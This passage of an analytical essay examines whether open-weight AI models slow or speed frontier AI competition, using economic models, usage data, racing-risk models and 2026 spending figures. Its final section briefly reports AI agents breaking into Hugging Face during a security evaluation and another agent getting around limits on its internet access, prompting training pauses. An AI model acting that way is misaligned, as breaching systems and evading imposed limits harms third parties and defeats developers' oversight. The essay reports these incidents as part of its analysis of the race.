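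This weakens one argument that open models speed up the race. If a free model learns from a developer's releases, that developer can slow down without the free model overtaking it. But this works only when there is one leader. If Anthropic slowed down, Moonshot could learn from OpenAI's models instead, and Anthropic would still lose its lead. Distillation also explains only part of the open models' progress, since their developers pre-train their own models and do research.

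### Who can end the free releases

Meta's policy changes show how much the supply of open models depends on a few companies' plans. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which people could use only through Meta's apps or through paid or restricted access to its servers. Four months later it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026). People could still use the old Llama weights during this time, but only Meta could decide whether to publish new ones.

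Android and Chromium depend on Google in the same way, so they are the best precedents. Linux is a poor one because, if IBM stopped contributing, many other companies would still need the code and could share the cost of maintaining it.

Developers also become less willing to publish the weights of their models as the models improve. Habibi compared major language models with the best open model available when each came out. When a model's lead was 10 points larger on a 100-point test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish the weights. Large technology companies were more likely to publish than other businesses. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, developers likewise tend to keep their strongest models closed, because they can earn enough by selling access.

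Most open releases probably come from companies that are behind, and a company that took the lead would have a reason to stop releasing its models openly. If so, open models will tend to stay a few months behind the best closed ones. In Taylor's model of the incentive to race, these free models reduce a closed developer's revenue but do not affect its decision to upgrade.

Governments affect the supply too. Chinese developers benefit from state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing and vouchers that help companies pay for AI services. Taboga warns that this support doesn't mean subsidies explain any particular model's low price, because good engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices. Other governments can reduce demand. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule that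 July. A US bill to stop federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries had not passed by August 2026.

Such bans are harder to justify when an agency runs the weights on its own computers, because it does not have to send any data to China. The weights could still contain security risks, so the agency would have to test them.

### What customers use and pay for

Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, offers some evidence of how people respond to cheaper models. Taboga cites an MIT Sloan article about a study of this traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, although open models reached about 90% of their performance. The study reported that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, but its average prices, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, imply about eight times.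 It estimated that moving more work to open models could be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy.

Taboga's own estimates show a large change by the following summer. They count tokens handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | Four US developers' closed models (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | Four developers' share |
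|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The 2025 study's 80% covers closed models from every company over several months, while Taboga's 23% covers those of only four companies in a single week. Closed models from Alibaba, for example, fall under Taboga's "all other models", so the share of all closed models in July 2026 was probably above 23%. Taboga's own figures, which fell from 62% to 23%, give a more reliable comparison because they share the same definition.

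Even so, OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the data leave out people who subscribe to ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic. Tokens are also a poor guide to revenue. If the four developers charged the average closed-model price from 2025 and everyone else charged the average open-model price, their 23% of the tokens would bring in about 70% of the revenue.

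The four developers' share barely moved in the year after R1's release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that generate Anthropic's annualized revenue of more than $65 billion. Kimi K3 came out only four days before the last week in the table began, so earlier models must explain most of the fall in share.

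Use of the four developers' closed models almost tripled in the six months when their share fell most, which is the most important result for research budgets. Lipitor's American sales, by contrast, collapsed in the year after generics arrived. Some customers have left closed AI models just as completely. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But total demand grew fast enough to outweigh such losses.

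### Openness and the customer's investment

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Fasheng Xu and colleagues, uses a two-period model to work out when openness causes a developer to lose a customer. In the first period, one developer supplies a company that builds an application for the public. In the second, a rival developer offers another AI model at a low fee.

The application company decides how much effort to put into adapting the AI model. Openness, $\eta_1$, makes this cheaper but also makes it easier to switch to the rival later. Against that, the application company learns from experience. If its first-period effort is $Q_1$ and the strength of learning is $k$, it stays with the first developer when

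$$kQ_1 \geq \eta_1$$

that is, when its experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it with the rival. The developer then has three possible strategies. The table applies the paper's equations to one of its numerical examples, in which the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Strength of learning | Strategy | First fee | Openness | Effort, first period | Effort, second period | Customer stays? |
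|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | No |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 7.6 | Yes |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | Yes |

When learning from use is weak, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. When learning is stronger, the developer withholds some material to keep the customer. When it is stronger still, the developer charges a low fee and gains so much experience from the extra use that it can publish almost everything and still keep the customer.

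A law that requires full openness can backfire in the last case. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its first fee to 2.5. First-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, second-period effort rises only from 13.6 to 14.1, and total welfare drops by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with the rival's AI model. In the other two cases, the law either changes nothing or raises welfare.

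In this analysis, the customer invests in adaptation, but developers do no research to improve their AI models. Because model quality is fixed, the results cannot show whether openness slows or speeds the race. They do show that a developer can compete with an open rival through its fees and its customers' experience, without having a better AI model.

### Where a developer can retreat

Drug makers facing competition from generics could move to biologics, which the law protected for longer. AI developers have no class of model with similar legal protection. If a developer can avoid competing with free models only by building a more capable one, money that a drug company would have moved into another field would instead go into advancing the frontier, which drives the AI race.

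A better model would protect a company from free ones only briefly, though, and not every company could afford to keep building new ones. In Habibi's theoretical model, both small and large firms may build new AI models while the free ones are modest, but only larger firms are likely to do so once the free ones are good. Open models could then leave fewer developers at the frontier, each spending more.

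Developers that charge for their models also have advantages over free rivals besides capability. Google has its search index and YouTube, and every developer with many customers learns from those customers' questions and corrections. Several American developers publish smaller open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, while charging for their best ones. Taboga says American developers increasingly sell complete systems, and that these earn higher margins than the models alone. The closest precedent is Apple, which sold the iPhone's software and hardware only together. A developer that falls back on selling systems may spend more on products and customer service than on its next model.

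Which shelter a developer chooses will depend partly on how much customers will pay for extra capability. A company that uses AI for difficult programming or scientific research may pay a great deal for a small improvement that lets it finish work it otherwise could not, while one that uses AI to sort emails may not notice the difference. If most customers become like the second company, AI developers will face the same problem as Sun, which found too few buyers who needed Solaris's better features.

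## What AI developers and states expect to win

Too few customers would pay for Solaris's better features, and Sun's research budget eventually shrank. An AI developer in that position might keep building better models if its managers or its government wanted something besides sales. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because Sun, Nokia and Pfizer had no such reason to continue. A better phone or cholesterol drug gave nobody a military advantage, and none of these companies' products could do much of the work of designing its successor.

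### Aims besides sales

*2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that democracies must lead in AI. Anthropic expects the countries that build the most capable systems to shape the rules for using them. It also expects AI to affect the military balance, because a government could within weeks start using a new AI ability to select targets or find software flaws. Anthropic wants the American government to tighten limits on chip sales to Chinese developers and to stop those developers from distilling American models. It thinks these measures might "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

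Anthropic calls the competition a race, but cautions that the word can wrongly suggest that one side will eventually win for good. Many of its proposals would slow Chinese developers rather than speed up American ones. It warns that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and argues that a large lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. Restrictions on Chinese developers would also help Anthropic's sales, so readers can't tell from the paper how much each motive matters.

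Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that both countries had good reason to keep developing AI because it had "so much economic value, so much military value". He expected those incentives to stay strong unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security but did not explain the threat. The article also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Anthropic says that China's army uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

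These examples suggest that governments want to use powerful AI and to control who else can use it. They are weaker evidence that governments will pay to develop the next model, since private companies trained the models in these examples.

### When a government is behind

Taylor's model assumes a developer wants revenue, so a better open model can only reduce the developer's incentive to upgrade or leave it unchanged. One reader of her post thought governments might respond differently. A government that is far behind may decide it cannot catch up, and spend its money on other ways to protect itself from a rival's AI. If its researchers then get close to the leaders by studying an open model, it may decide to compete.

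A company that has fallen behind could learn from the open model too, but it would lose much of the profit it hoped for. Some invented figures show the difference.

| | Cost of catching up ($ billion) | Chance of success | Value of success ($ billion) | Expected gain after costs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or company, before the open model | 50 | 5% | 500 | −25 |
| Government, after the open model | 30 | 20% | 500 | +70 |
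| Company, after the open model | 30 | 20% | 100 | −10 |

The open model makes catching up cheaper and more likely for both the company and the government. But the company also loses most of its future customers to the open model, so only the government decides to compete.

A government that only wants help with paperwork can use the open model and save the cost of training its own. But a government that wants a military advantage needs a better model, because other governments can download the same open weights.

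*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind the leader and would catch up in 12 months if the leader stopped. Under these assumptions, the country at first gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader and the rest from its own research. The 81% is therefore a result of the model's assumptions and not a measurement. China also depends less on foreign open models than the reader's argument assumes, because Chinese companies publish some of the strongest ones. The argument may fit other countries better now. The American government could also have a reason to hurry when it sees Chinese models only a few months behind.

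A close rival can make a leader less careful, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed with a simple model. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds powerful AI first. It succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, $e$, measures how much a team would dislike a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads by $\Delta$, it chooses

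$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or complete safety if $\Delta$ is at least as large as $e$.

With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If an open model helps the second team halve the gap, the chance rises to 70%. Reducing enmity to 0.5 would bring it back to 40%. Two hostile governments probably have more enmity than two companies competing for customers, so an open model that narrowed the gap between the governments could do more harm. The mathematical model doesn't include budgets or customers, so it describes how carefully teams work but not how much they would spend.

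### Someone still has to pay

Training a model costs the same whether the developer wants profit or military power. Anthropic says that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to keep up with American ones, even though the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Anthropic was asking for tighter controls, so it had reason to stress its competitors' weaknesses, but American spending is clearly larger. Four American technology companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026 alone.

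Anthropic needs outside money too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that the company made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. That is about eight times its annualized revenue that summer, so Anthropic will need rapid growth or more investment to meet these commitments.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the prices they could get depended on investors believing the best AI would stay scarce. One AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. As Lambert argued, investors who expect this will provide less money, whatever a developer's founders hope to achieve.

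*Moonshot's Red Queen* (2026), a commentary on Kimi K3, gives two reasons to doubt that open models will cut investment soon. Kimi K3 appears weaker on difficult reasoning tasks, which may be the most valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products built around their models and are moving into fields such as biotechnology, where better models may earn more.

Some investors may also be paying for a chance at a much larger return. The commentary quotes a leaked presentation for one of Anthropic's earlier funding rounds, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Investors who believe this may accept years of losses. An open model would then threaten funding mainly by showing how short the lead is. Kimi K3 came out about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its most advanced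 model at the time, and the commentary presents this as a sign that the lead was less durable than it had seemed.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to separate developers' motives for moving fast. It models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses a fixed share for research on more capable models, and uses the rest to serve customers. Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at one developer ruins all three.

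A developer in the model hurries because it prefers to earn money sooner, because most of the danger it adds falls on the others, and because finishing first improves its chance of a commercial prize. Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month of delay $V$. A developer accepts the delay only if

$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payment is worth if it comes a month later), and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The last symbol, $\kappa$, is how strongly a head start improves the chance of winning the prize. A rule that bound all three developers would accept the delay if $V \geq r$, because a delay for everyone doesn't change who wins.

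Gan sets $r$ at 0.25% a month, $\pi$ at one half and $\kappa$ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A racing developer waits another month only if doing so reduces the danger by at least 8.25%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from the danger to others and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The common rule requires a reduction of only 0.25%.

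| | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Racing, with $\kappa$ halved | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Racing, with $\kappa$ doubled | 95% | 15 | 81% |

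Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap, because the two motives strengthen each other. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Much of this follows from the starting assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing developers use half their computing power for research, and chose $\kappa$ to produce that share. The paper therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not how strong it is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of $\kappa$ produces the assumed behaviour.

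In the model, if every developer published all its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would take full account of the danger its research created and slow down to the pace of the common rule. This agrees with Taylor's guess that openness does not speed up a commercial race, but the result requires the leaders to publish too. OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their findings private, and most strong open-weight models arrive months after the closed ones they match. With Gan's $\kappa$, even a four-month head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 35%.

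In this model, income from customers does not affect developers' choices, so the model cannot show what happens when a free product takes their sales. It also leaves out any military advantage from winning, and foreign rivals who could learn from published findings. The last omission matters most for open AI models, because foreign governments could use the findings to catch up.

### A lead that grows

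A head start is worth more if it makes the next model easier to build. Suppose a developer is $G$ months ahead, and each month of lead makes its research faster by a fraction $g$. Competitors learn from its models and publications, which closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month. The lead then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (g - \delta)G$$

and grows only if $g$ is greater than $\delta$. Take a developer that starts four months ahead and gains 5% in speed for each month of lead. If competitors learn nothing from it, the lead grows to about 7.3 months after a year. If they close 10% of the gap each month, close to the rate in Gan's model of two countries, the lead shrinks to about 2.2 months. Open releases and distillation both make it easier to learn from a leader, so they could stop a lead from growing even when AI speeds up research.

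Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*, which the company published that June. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

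Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test has a fixed goal and a clear score, so it is weak evidence of how well a model can choose what to study.

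Skill at choosing the next step in a research project is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude judged the answers, and preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test only covered moments when people had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude usually has better judgement. In September the company said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made those ratings as well.

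None of these measures shows that faster research now sustains itself without people. Anthropic wrote in June that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor and might never do so. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities began rising faster in 2024, but then rose steadily by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. A self-reinforcing lead should eventually increase that rate. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models has also stayed at a few months, although developers may have better unreleased models.

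### Spending and pauses in 2026

In the precedents, companies with other profitable businesses could keep investing after a free product arrived. Companies that depended on the product the free one replaced often held their budgets steady for a few years and then cut them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have large businesses besides AI. The table shows how much each planned to spend on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

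| | January forecast ($ billion) | July forecast ($ billion) | October forecast ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The January figure for Microsoft is an estimate. The company lowered its forecast in October because suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

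The four companies invested $496.7 billion from January to September 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. The 2026 investment used almost all of the $498 billion their operations brought in. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same period of 2026. Pfizer, by contrast, bought back more shares as it cut research.

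Open models evidently did not stop this growth, but that does not prove they caused it. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that revenue at Google's cloud business more than doubled in the third quarter and revenue from Microsoft's Azure grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand for computing power still exceeded supply. As with Nvidia's growing sales, nobody knows how much of this spending would have happened without open models, or how much of it pays for training.

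The forecasts are also a poor test of whether AI companies will repeat what happened to Sun, because none of the four companies depends mainly on selling access to an AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Sun's position. The October forecasts came less than two years after R1's release, and Sun kept its research budget roughly level for longer than that after its sales collapsed.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, for reasons unrelated to lost sales. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got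 around limits on its internet access. Both companies' revenue was growing quickly, so it is unlikely that they cited safety to hide weak sales.

According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, both also supported an open letter on deliberately pacing automated AI development. A pause by one company may achieve little if the others continue. In Gan's model of three developers, if one slows to the pace that a common rule would set for all three, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. In September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI.
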